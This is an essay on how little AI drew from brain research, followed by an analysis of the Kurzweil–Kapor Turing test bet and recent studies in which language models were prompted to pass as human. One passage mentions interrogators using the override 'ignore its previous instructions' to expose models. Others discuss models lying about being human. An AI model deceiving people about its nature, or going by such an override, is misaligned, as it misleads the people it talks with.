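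Backpropagation replaced Fukushima's learning rule. According to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Yann LeCun and colleagues applied it to Fukushima's kind of layer in 1989. Backpropagation is an application of calculus, not a discovery about neurons. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* describes one of their networks, which read digits from 16-by-16-pixel images. In earlier work the team had chosen the weights of the first few layers by hand, but in this network backpropagation set all the weights. After rejecting the roughly 9% of postal digits it classified with the least confidence, the network misread 1% of the rest.

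In 2012, AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network, beat its rivals at sorting new photographs into a thousand categories. After training on more than a million photographs, it left the right answer out of its top five guesses about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Lindsay concludes that the features neuroscientists had found could support vision and needed only the right learning algorithm and data. That is fair, but neither the algorithm nor the data came from neuroscience, and it took 32 years to combine them with Fukushima's design. She adds that the engineers who have improved these networks since 2012 have not been trying to match biology.

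Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, tested how much of the design is still necessary in vision software. They used the vision transformer, a newer type of network that had already dropped the progression from small areas to large ones. It cuts an image into square patches, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Nguyen and colleagues removed this assumption too by feeding in each pixel separately, so the network had to learn which pixels are close to each other. Accuracy on a set of small photographs rose from 83.7% to 86.4% for a model of the same size.

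The improvement requires much more computation, because the network compares every input with every other. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of the usual size, so using pixels as inputs requires about 65,000 times as many comparisons. The assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together is therefore still useful in practice, although the network can learn it.

Nguyen and colleagues did not find a way to remove weight copying at the same time. Hubel and Wiesel had found cells with the same preferences in different places, but the exact copying was Fukushima's assumption. So he had little biological evidence for the part of the design that is hardest to do without.

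Convolutional networks are still the best example of a brain finding that became useful software. The finding came first, its influence is easy to trace, and for several years no rival method matched the results. But engineers took only the broad idea of looking for the same small features everywhere and then combining them, and the networks learned the rest through training. As Lindsay notes, the first layer of a trained network develops filters much like simple cells without anyone designing them.

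### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method of predicting future rewards, was developed before researchers discovered that it closely matches the behaviour of neurons that release dopamine. People still often cite it as something AI borrowed from the brain because of that match.

By the early 1970s psychologists had a mathematical model in which animals learn only when an outcome differs from what they expected. Starkweather and Uchida describe how computer scientists later built a similar idea into TD learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988. The program updates its prediction at every step:

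surprise = reward now + next prediction − current prediction

new prediction = current prediction + learning rate × surprise

(The full version counts distant rewards slightly less than immediate ones.)

Suppose a bell is always followed by juice worth 1 point, and the learning rate is 0.1. At first the bell predicts nothing, so the juice causes a surprise of 1 and the prediction rises to 0.1. The next surprise is 0.9 and the prediction rises to 0.19. After many repetitions the bell predicts the full point. The juice then causes no surprise, but the bell causes a surprise of 1 because nothing predicts it. If the juice doesn't arrive, the surprise is −1.

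In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and they briefly fell silent when the juice failed to arrive. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) interpreted these recordings using TD learning, an algorithm whose prediction error follows the same pattern. They also wrote that data on how animals learn predictions had originally inspired the algorithm.

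AI borrowed mainly from the psychology of animal behaviour. Sutton and his supervisor, Andrew Barto, also started from a 1972 speculation by Harry Klopf, a US Air Force scientist, that each neuron tries to maximise its own version of pleasure. Nobody had yet made the dopamine recordings, so they could not have contributed to the algorithm.

TD learning has performed very well. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro used it to train TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. After about 1.5 million games against itself, TD-Gammon played close to the level of the world's best players. The program used nothing derived from research on dopamine.

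In 2017 AI researchers found that programs learned video games better when they predicted the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. In 2020 a team that included several DeepMind researchers reported evidence that dopamine neurons in mice do something similar. As in the earlier case, AI research gave neuroscientists a theory to test, which is valuable but the opposite of what Kurzweil had planned.

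### Lloyd Watts and Audience's chips

Lloyd Watts came closer than anyone else to carrying out Kurzweil's plan. Kurzweil cited Watts's model of hearing in 2002 and later became an adviser to Watts's company, Audience. According to MIT Technology Review's *Clear Calls* (2008), Watts was a doctoral student in Carver Mead's group at Caltech when he began in 1989 to study the auditory pathway, which carries signals from the inner ear through the brainstem to the cortex.

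From 1998 to 2002, Watts built working models of parts of the auditory pathway and checked them with the neuroscientists who had done the original research (Watts 2007, *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*). The company Audience then worked on speech recognition for two years before it decided to remove background noise from phone calls. In *Mimicking Ear Makes Mobile Calls Clear*, Greenemeier quotes Watts as saying that the company worked out how the brain separates sounds in general before it found this application.

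The software first splits sound into frequency bands, much as the cochlea in the inner ear does, separating pitches finely at low frequencies and tracking timing precisely at high ones. It then measures the cues people use to tell sounds apart, such as pitch, direction and when each sound begins. It groups components with similar cues, which separates a voice from a siren, for example. Finally, it keeps the speaker's group and turns it back into sound.

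Watts departed from biology when a product required it. Neurons communicate in pulses, but Audience used ordinary digital numbers. Audience also had to turn its analysis back into sound, which the brain never has to do, because a phone has to send a clean voice to the person at the other end.

Audience's sales rose from $6 million in 2009 to $98 million in 2011, according to Renaissance Capital's *iPhone technology supplier Audience sets terms for $79 million US IPO* (2012). MacRumors' *iPhone 4 Noise Cancellation Delivered by Chip From Audience* (2011) reports that Apple used one of the company's chips in the iPhone 4, and Apple later built the technology into the iPhone 4S's processor. In September 2012 Audience announced that Apple would probably not use the next version of its technology. Its shares fell over 40% in after-hours trading, according to MacRumors' *Apple 'Unlikely' to Use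 Audience's New Noise Suppression Technology in iPhone 5* (2012). MacRumors inferred that Apple had found something better or cheaper. By early 2015 Audience's quarterly sales were half those of a year earlier, and in July the microphone maker Knowles (2015) announced that it had bought the company.

We cannot tell from sales whether the brain-derived design was better than the alternatives. Watts, Massie and colleagues (2008), in *Voice Processor based on the Human Hearing System*, report that listeners rated calls 0.77 points higher on a five-point scale when the chip was on. That is a useful improvement, but the test compared the chip only with no noise suppression. Audience had also led the work on the testing standard.

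Experiments on other software give some idea of how much imitating the ear matters. Ditter and Gerkmann (2019), in *A Multi-Phase Gammatone Filterbank for Speech Separation via TasNet*, took a neural network that separates overlapping voices and replaced its trained first stage with fixed filters modelled on the ear. This improved the separation by 0.7 decibels. They could also cut the number of filters from 512 to 128 without losing performance. They had tried ear-like filters because the trained ones already resembled them.

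*A comparison of handcrafted, parameterized, and learnable features for speech separation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) then compared more options. Ear-like filters, trained filters and standard Fourier analysis, which is not based on the ear, all performed about equally well when the network could learn its final stage. The ear's design is evidently good, but engineers can get the same result in other ways. These experiments tested only the imitation of the cochlea, not Audience's use of pitch and direction to group sounds, which may have mattered more.

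Later noise suppression relies much more on training. Communications of the ACM describes earbuds whose neural networks isolate the wearer's voice. The developers compare part of the method to how the brain finds a sound's direction from when it reaches each ear.

Watts's larger project was to build a machine that hears as people do. In 2007 he thought a realistic model of the whole auditory pathway might be ready between 2015 and 2020. In *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway*, Watts (2012) reported that the cochlea and brainstem had been well understood by 2003, but that research on the cortical regions that understand speech was still under way, with much left to do over the next 15 years. That year Google began using trained neural networks to recognise speech on Android phones. Allen and Greaves would have expected work on the model to slow down when it reached the cortex,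 but not that speech recognition software would arrive before the model was finished.

### Theories of the whole cortex

Jeff Hawkins and Kurzweil each hoped to find a single algorithm that the whole neocortex uses. Finding it would be far more valuable than modeling one sense, because the same program could then learn to see, hear and speak.

Hawkins, the founder of the handheld computer company Palm, argued in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that the neocortex works by constantly predicting what it will sense next. He co-founded Numenta in 2005 to turn the theory into software. Its main program, hierarchical temporal memory, learns sequences with simulated columns of neurons. When a familiar sequence begins, the program primes the cells that represent the next item. A primed cell fires first and stops the others in its column from firing, so the same musical note activates different cells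 in different tunes. If a note was not predicted, no cell in its column is primed and the whole column fires.

This makes it easy to detect unusual events, and Numenta used the software to spot faults in computer servers. On a benchmark that Numenta itself designed and published in 2015, its detector scored higher than open-source ones from Twitter and Etsy. But Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh argued in 2021 that this benchmark and several other popular ones were too flawed to show which methods were best. Hierarchical temporal memory never competed with deep learning at recognising photographs or producing language.

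Numenta later applied one of its principles, that only a small share of neurons are active at once, to ordinary neural networks. In 2021 it reported that this made a small speech network run up to 100 times as fast on specialised chips. In Hawkins's newer theory, every column of the cortex learns its own models of objects, and the columns vote on what they are sensing. Monty, a program based on this theory, can recognise several dozen household objects by moving a sensor over them. It learns new objects quickly but is far from a general algorithm for intelligence.

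Kurzweil's 2012 theory has a similar structure. As he told O'Keefe, the neocortex consists of about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons each, and every module learns to recognise one pattern. Some modules recognise the strokes of a letter, some the whole letter, and some a whole word. Signals also travel back down from the word modules to the letter modules. After someone reads A-P-P-L, the module for "apple" makes the module for the letter E more sensitive, so a smudged E is still readable.

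Kurzweil's 300 million modules, at 100 neurons each, would need 30 billion neurons, but the whole cortex has only about 16 billion. The theory could still be right if the modules were smaller or fewer, but the error suggests he did not derive it from careful measurements of the brain.

In *Ray Kurzweil’s Dubious New Theory of Mind* (2012), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, pointed out that Kurzweil's theory resembled both the neocognitron and Hawkins's system. His most damaging criticism, reprinted in *Early take on Kurzweil's 'How to Create a Mind'* (2012), was that Kurzweil had reverse-engineered his own companies' computer systems rather than the brain. Prospect's *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"* also mocks the "happy coincidence" that the neocortex works like Kurzweil's old voice-recognition software. A review quoted in The New Atlantis traces the theory to his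 even older text-recognition systems.

Marcus's criticism means that the successful software cannot count as evidence for reverse-engineering, because Kurzweil's companies had built it decades before he published the theory. The theory could still be true, since engineers and evolution might have found the same solution.

Google hired Kurzweil the month after the book came out, as The American Conservative's *Never Mind Humanity* notes. In 2017 his group there rebuilt Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails. Kurzweil and his colleague Brian Strope described the new design as hierarchical, in keeping with Kurzweil's theory. It performed as well as an earlier type of network while using a small fraction of the computation. But it consisted of ordinary neural networks trained by backpropagation, so we can learn little from its success about whether the neocortex is made of pattern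 recognisers.

### What language models owe to neuroscience

Language models descend from the artificial neuron that Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, proposed in 1943. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the early artificial neuron already had the main characteristics of the units in modern networks. But McCulloch and Pitts's networks could not learn, and *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) says the first networks to learn from labelled examples were essentially a form of linear regression, a statistical method from the early 1800s. Their mathematics could therefore have developed without anyone thinking about neurons, but people interested in brains were the ones who connected many such units into networks.

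The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, came from work on machine translation. Earlier translation networks processed a sentence one word at a time, which made poor use of graphics processors, which can do many calculations at once. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed a network that processes all the words together.

It does this through a calculation called attention. The network computes three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. To update one word, it compares that word's query with the key of every word in the sentence and takes a weighted average of the values:

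weight of word *j* = exp(query · key*ⱼ* ÷ √*d*) ÷ total for all words

output = sum of (weight of word *j* × value of word *j*)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and *d* is the length of each list. In "The cat slept because it was tired", the query for "it" should match the key for "cat", so the new numbers for "it" will contain information about the cat.

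Vaswani and colleagues defended the design with translation scores and training times. Their larger model beat the best earlier systems after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. "Attention" is a term from psychology, but the calculation is more like a database lookup. The software again came first, and neuroscientists later showed that transformers are mathematically similar to some models of the hippocampus.

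Language models also draw on research into animal learning, because developers often train them further with reinforcement learning, and some versions of it calculate TD-style surprises. Overall, though, neuroscience's contribution to language models is old and fairly small. It supplied the idea of many simple units with adjustable connections. It may also have given researchers the confidence to keep working on neural networks through decades of poor results, since the brain proved that something similar could work. Turning the idea into a language model took backpropagation, the transformer and an enormous amount of text and computing power.

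### The case that AI still needs the brain

Brain research could still contribute more to AI than it has so far. Some researchers think today's methods will stall before reaching human-level AI and that the missing principles are in the brain.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that AI researchers overestimate the role of learning. Much of what animals can do must come from their genes, since spiders hunt from birth and colts walk within hours. Like Kurzweil, Zador drew on the small size of the genome, and he concluded that evolution had found compact rules for building circuits that work almost immediately. In 2023 he and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must behave like the living one. They thought AI should start from the skills people share with other animals, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to develop.

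Adam Marblestone, who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, suggested in 2016 with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording that the brain trains its regions on many different goals, which change as a child grows up. A language model, by contrast, gets most of its knowledge from one goal, predicting text. If Marblestone is right, much of the brain's evolved sophistication may lie in its goals rather than its learning algorithm.

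Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain in a similar way. He estimates that about 96% of it, including the cortex, learns from scratch during life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains built-in drives such as hunger, curiosity and the desire for approval, and rewards the learning part based on those drives. Byrnes expects that an AI built this way would eventually overtake language models.

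The strongest evidence for all three is how efficiently people learn. They need far fewer words than a language model, so a much better way of learning must be possible. They also keep learning throughout their lives, and their brains use little energy. The main question is whether developers need to discover how the brain does these things or can get similar results another way.

### Learning from little data: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

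A recent model seemed to show that copying the brain could solve the data problem. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with only 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples and no text. It solved extremely hard Sudoku puzzles almost perfectly, while the language models tested for comparison solved none.

It also did well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists the skills involved, such as identifying objects, recognising symmetry and counting. The model scored 40.3% on the public puzzles, ahead of OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high at 34.5%.

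Wang and colleagues credited three principles of the brain: that it works in a hierarchy, that higher levels work more slowly, and that signals loop back. Their network has a fast part for details and a slow part for planning:

new fast state = *f*(old fast state, slow state, puzzle)

new slow state = *g*(old slow state, fast state), once every *T* fast steps

An outer loop then feeds the result back into the whole network, which can improve its answer over several rounds. During training, the network gets feedback after every round.

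ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* put this account to the test. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, first tried the model on hidden puzzles and got a score of 32%, which it considered impressive for such a small network. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 the model scored 2%. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

| Change | Effect on ARC-AGI-1 score |
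|---|---|
| Replace the fast and slow parts with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
| Allow one round of improvement instead of none | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight rounds | Doubles |
| Train only on the puzzles used in the evaluation | Falls from 41% to 31% |

The two-speed hierarchy, the most distinctive brain-inspired part, contributed little, and even the 5 points may partly reflect the extra computation it used. The outer loop accounted for most of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues also justified the loop on biological grounds, comparing its feedback to brain rhythms that control when learning happens. But ARC Prize notes that the loop is similar to one in the Universal Transformer, which engineers introduced in 2018. Although the loop may well resemble something in the brain, engineers didn't need neuroscience to invent it.

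The claim about data is also weaker than it sounds. The training program made up to 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating it, flipping it or changing its colours, so 960 puzzles could become nearly a million. The model also learned each puzzle's rule during training and could not attempt a puzzle it had not trained on, whereas a person can work out a new puzzle's rule in a minute or two.

Later results support the same conclusion. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, a single small network applied repeatedly, can match or beat more complex hierarchical designs. The Tiny Recursive Model paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

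Large general-purpose models also did much better than the brain-inspired one. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with low effort and 88% with high effort, but questions whether such models find the same abstract rules as people do. *From Priors to Predictions* (2025) argues for models whose building blocks reflect how the brain might reason, but acknowledges that a flexible enough model can always find some other way to solve a problem. This difference in method matters to psychologists, and may matter to engineers if shortcuts fail on unfamiliar problems, but it does not show that human-level performance requires human methods.

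None of this closes the gap in data efficiency between people and language models. Developers have mostly compensated by using more data, which works well for mathematics and programming but less well for skills such as research taste, where examples are scarce.

### Continual learning, energy and drives

A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Training it on new material can damage what it learned earlier, whereas a person can learn a new colleague's name without forgetting everyone else's. One popular theory is that people avoid this because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and replays them, often during sleep, so that the cortex can learn them gradually.

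Replay has already worked in software. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play Atari games by storing its experiences and practising on random samples of them. Without replay, its score on the game Breakout fell from 317 to 10. DeepMind called the method biologically inspired, but Long-Ji Lin had used it in AI in 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. So replay is essential to the program, but it isn't a clear case of reverse-engineering. Developers of language models currently rely on periodic retraining and written notes that the models can consult. These methods are clumsier than human memory but may be good enough for many jobs.

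The brain's low energy use is a weak reason to expect today's methods to fail. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain, and performs roughly the 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about 10 cents an hour, far less than a person's wages. Large models need many such chips, though each group of chips serves many users. Much of the brain's energy advantage comes from its hardware. *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* (Watts 2008) attributes a factor of nearly a thousand to the brain's very low voltage, which software cannot copy.

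Built-in drives are the most promising of these ideas. Models are weakest at skills for which developers cannot easily define a reward. People develop judgement in those areas anyway, so evolution must have given them some internal signal to learn from. If neuroscientists worked out how the brainstem and hypothalamus generate curiosity or the desire for approval, programmers might be able to train AI with the same signals. This would require understanding only a small part of the brain, so it is a much easier project than the one Kurzweil described in 2002. But nobody has yet turned a detailed account of these circuits into software that competes with the best language models.

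## What a bet on the Turing test can show

The first serious contender in Kurzweil's bet will probably be a language model, which owes little to research on the brain. The bet's terms are in *Bet 1* (2002), an entry in Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's register of long-term wagers. They let the computer use any nonbiological technology, including simulated neurons, but not living neurons. So the bet tests Kurzweil's date but not his method, since he could win even if he was wrong about where the software would come from.

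### The rules

A three-person committee organises the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each join it or name a substitute, and those two members choose a third whose view is somewhere between theirs. The committee picks three judges and three human foils. The foils compete with the computer to seem human, and the judges must not know them personally or by reputation.

Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The candidates are free to lie, so the computer can invent a childhood. Each judge then calls each candidate human or machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

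- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils.

The median is the middle one of a candidate's three ranks. In this invented example, the computer fails:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Foil B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

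Each of the three judges ranked at least one foil below the computer, so all three may have called it human. But its median rank is above only one foil's.

### Why a perfect impersonator could fail

Suppose the judges can't tell the computer from a person at all and rank the four candidates independently. Each judge is then equally likely to give any order. If we list the candidates by median rank and break ties at random, the computer is equally likely to come first, second, third or last. First or second place is enough to pass the ranking, so it passes at least half the time. It sometimes passes from a lower place too, because it only has to equal two of the foils. Counting all the possible rankings gives a chance of 9/16, or about 56%.

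The first condition need not make the test any harder to pass. Suppose each judge calls the lowest-ranked candidate a machine and the others human. The computer then fails the first condition only if at least two judges rank it last. That gives it a median rank of 1, so it fails the ranking as well. On these assumptions, a computer that nobody can distinguish from a person still fails about 44% of the time.

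A trial is one set of interviews and votes, and each official session must include at least three trials. The rules Kurzweil published do not specify how to combine the results. If the trials are independent, the perfect impersonator has an 18% chance of passing all three, a 59% chance of passing at least two and a 92% chance of passing at least one. Read literally, the rules may require only one success, because they define a pass by the votes in a single trial, but then it would be odd to require three trials. The committee would have to settle this, preferably before anyone sees the votes.

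Kurzweil can also try more than once, because he or another committee member can pay for sessions before the final one in 2029. The Long Now Foundation can refuse to run more than two of these early sessions. With three sessions in all, the perfect impersonator would have a 93% chance of passing two trials out of three in at least one session.

### Turing's forecast and Eugene Goostman

Turing made a much easier prediction in 1950. He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning, so the machine would succeed at least 30% of the time. He presented this as a forecast, not as a pass mark.

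The organisers of a 2014 contest at the University of Reading treated the forecast as a pass mark anyway. According to the Daily Dot, they announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations. Kastrenakes notes in *Google futurist Ray Kurzweil and other experts say chatbot didn’t pass* that the program pretended to be a 13-year-old writing in a second language. Judges could therefore excuse the bad grammar, ignorance and irrelevant answers that usually expose a chatbot.

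Kurzweil rejected the result rather than try to claim victory, in a statement reprinted by Integral Options (2014). *How hard should the Turing test be?* reports that he published a transcript of the program's poor conversation and predicted a long period of dubious claims. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the contest settled the bet, Kapor replied, "Not at all". The bet's detailed rules clearly helped, because both men could see that a five-minute contest didn't meet them.

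### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Language models have since produced much better results. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had interrogators exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then choose which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the person trying to seem human. Conversations lasted up to five minutes.

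Some models received a short prompt telling them to convince the interrogator they were human, along with recent news and other background. Others also received a persona, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows written rules. The table shows how often interrogators chose each machine as the human. If they were guessing, the figure would be about 50%.

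| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Participants in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person far more often than chance would explain. Jones and Bergen count Llama as passing too, because its score was not significantly below 50%, but that is weaker evidence. The students chose Llama in 49 of 108 games, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. Llama may have been as convincing as a person, or the students may have been slightly better than chance at spotting it.

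These results greatly exceed the 30% in Turing's forecast, so the forecast had come true by 2025 at the latest, about 25 years after the date he gave. They also show that a 30% pass mark means little, since interrogators on Prolific chose ELIZA as the human 27% of the time. Goostman's 33% at the Reading contest is not much higher than that, though the contest had a different design.

Jones and Bergen then ran a 15-minute version with 205 people from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

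Extra time may have helped the interrogators. Llama's score on Prolific fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in fifteen-minute games, a drop that could easily be chance. In the five-minute games, interrogators were also more accurate against Llama when they talked for longer. GPT-5 scored well below GPT-4.5, but they are different models, so the comparison cannot show whether the extra ten minutes mattered.

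### What interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style and the flow of the conversation.

Questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to tell a machine from a person. This is evidence against Kapor, who expected such questions to expose a machine without a body. Jones and Bergen suggest that models do well because people have written so much about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did better when they typed nonsense or told the candidate to ignore its previous instructions. They rarely tried this, and those who did may have been better interrogators to begin with, but a judge in the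 bet could use the same methods for two hours.

### How the experiments differ from the bet

| | Jones and Bergen | Kurzweil and Kapor's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 or 15 minutes for both candidates together | 2 hours for each of four candidates |
| Judges | Students and paid online participants | Three people chosen by the committee |
| Human competitors | One other participant | Three foils, unknown to the judges |
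| Judges' task | Choose which candidate is human | Call each one human or machine, then rank all four |
| Standard | Not significantly below 50% over many games | Two judges fooled, and a median rank as high as two foils' |

If GPT-4.5's 73% win rate carried over to the bet, each judge would on average rank it above 2.2 of the three foils. A model that judges couldn't tell from a human would average 1.5. So the bet is hard because of the questioning rather than the scoring. A model would have to stay consistent for two hours while being questioned by people who may be much better at it than the average participant.

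Other experiments suggest that the conditions matter a lot. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) describes one with no time limit, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. In another, with conversations of about seven minutes, interrogators identified GPT-4 in nine games out of ten. Both experiments used older models than GPT-4.5, so some of the difference may come from progress in AI.

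Rahimov and colleagues also object that Jones and Bergen gave participants no bonus for a correct verdict and made them switch between asking and answering, which may have confused them. In their own five-minute test, the tester and the human responder worked together to expose the machine. Each earned an extra 50 cents if they succeeded, doubling their pay, and a quiz screened out people who had not understood the instructions. An ordinary language model failed this test, though it could pass a simpler one that had only one chat window and lasted two minutes. Because the tests differed in more than one way, the comparison does not show which change caused the model to fail.

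In their view, a score above 50% is a sign of a flawed experiment, because a machine cannot be more human than a human. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each candidate with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that some real people fit that idea better than others. This explains how GPT-4.5 could win so often, but it also means that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from a person. Interrogators noticed a real difference but misread it, and someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The bet's rules don't forbid judges from practising on language models beforehand, and practice with feedback might teach them to read the difference correctly.

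### What a pass would prove

According to Long Bets, Kurzweil argued that a machine would need fully human intelligence to pass a properly designed Turing test, and that "no set of tricks or simpler algorithms" would be enough. A competent judge can move from physics to a family quarrel to a joke, and no list of prepared answers could cover everything.

The persona results are a problem for this argument. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with either prompt, but its score rose from 36% to 73% when the prompt specified what kind of person to imitate. Much of the score in a five-minute test therefore depends on something other than intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". He thinks the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how on their own.

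Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone cannot make a model succeed, though superficial faults can make it fail, because a machine that wins half its games must seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This seems too strong. If an interrogator asks both candidates only about their weekend, the person has no chance to show any deeper ability, and style may decide the result.

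The bet gives judges much more time to test for intelligence. In two hours, a judge could invent a game, teach it to the candidate, play several rounds and then change a rule. An hour later, the judge could ask about a detail from the first ten minutes. To pass such a test, a model would have to learn, remember and reason well, so Kurzweil's claim is much more plausible for his own test than for a five-minute one. The claim still depends on the judges using their time this way, because even eight hours of small talk would be a poor test.

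Even a convincing pass would not establish human-level AI. Judges can't show the candidates a picture, so a model could pass without being able to count the objects in one. They also can't find out whether it could run a project for six months or choose a good research question, which current models do poorly. Language models have learned to converse much faster than they have learned some other intellectual work, so a pass in 2029 would show less than either man probably expected. In 2002 it was reasonable to assume that a machine capable of two hours of free conversation could also do most other intellectual work.

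### What a failure would prove

A machine could fail the Turing test because it isn't intelligent enough, or because it doesn't hide what it does better than a person would. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were unusually accurate when they judged a candidate to be human because it didn't know something.

A machine intelligent enough to pass might also fail because it won't pretend to be human. Jones calls the test "a game about lying" for the models, and AI companies try to train their models to be honest. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, one trader commenting on the question *AGI When?* argues that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. Kurzweil would then lose under the bet's terms, although the trader thinks Kapor might concede if he believed machines were intelligent enough to pass.

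So far, honesty training has not been much of an obstacle. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 posed as people when a prompt told them to. If a company blocked this, Kurzweil could enter a different model, such as Llama, which anybody can download and train further. Refusals would therefore be a problem mainly if the only models good enough to pass were ones that refused to pose as people.

As Turing recognised, failing the test would be much weaker evidence than passing it, but a transcript would help to show why the computer failed. The failure would count against Kurzweil's larger claim if the judges caught the computer contradicting itself or failing to learn a simple game, but not if they caught it because it explained tax law too well.

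### Proposals to replace the test

Rahimov and colleagues suggest making the test harder with expert judges, longer conversations, video calls and practical tasks such as building a website or placing an order online. The human competitor could be a professional programmer, and both competitors could use the internet. The harder test would cover more of what people do at work, but the machine would still have to hide anything it did better than a person.

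Others would stop comparing machines with people. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. They propose asking whether a system's mix of strengths and weaknesses suits a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable over time, and whether its use benefits society as a whole. These questions are better for deciding whether a hospital should use an AI system, but much less useful for settling a forecast, because a system could do well on all three and still be far from human-level in most respects.

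### The bet as evidence

A public bet commits a forecaster to a date and to terms that are hard to change later. But it reveals little about how likely each bettor thought he was to win.

Gwern notes in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that Long Bets requires even odds, so a person who is 55% confident makes the same bet as one who is 99% confident. The winner also can't keep the money. If Kapor wins, the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group he co-founded; if Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

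The returns are also poor. Long Bets puts the stakes in a cautious fund and keeps half the growth. Gwern guesses that the fund earns 3% a year at best, compared with about 7% for the stock market. At those rates, even somebody certain of winning a 27-year bet would raise more for charity by investing the money in stocks and donating it later. Each dollar staked would become $4.44 for the charity, including the loser's dollar, compared with $6.21 from stocks. Kurzweil and Kapor must have had other motives, such as publicity or the wish to put their views on record. They probably care more about their reputations than the stakes, which gives them some reason to be careful, but a bold forecast can also bring publicity whether or not it is right.

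The record of other predictions on Long Bets is a further reason for doubt. Gwern counted those that had expired by 2017 and, even judging them generously, found more than three times as many wrong as right.

Disputes over wording are another risk. The rules define a human as somebody whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, including an external computer. This sensibly prevents a foil from asking a chatbot for answers, but taken literally it might exclude anybody who uses AI at work, and six suitable people would then be hard to find in 2029. Kurzweil and Kapor can change a rule if they agree that it is unfair, inconsistent, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent.

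The rules also do not specify whether the judges should be experts. Experienced testers of language models may be much harder to fool than people who have never tried to expose one, so the committee's choice of judges could decide the bet. If the members chosen by Kurzweil and Kapor disagree, the third member may cast the deciding vote.

### A bet defined by tasks

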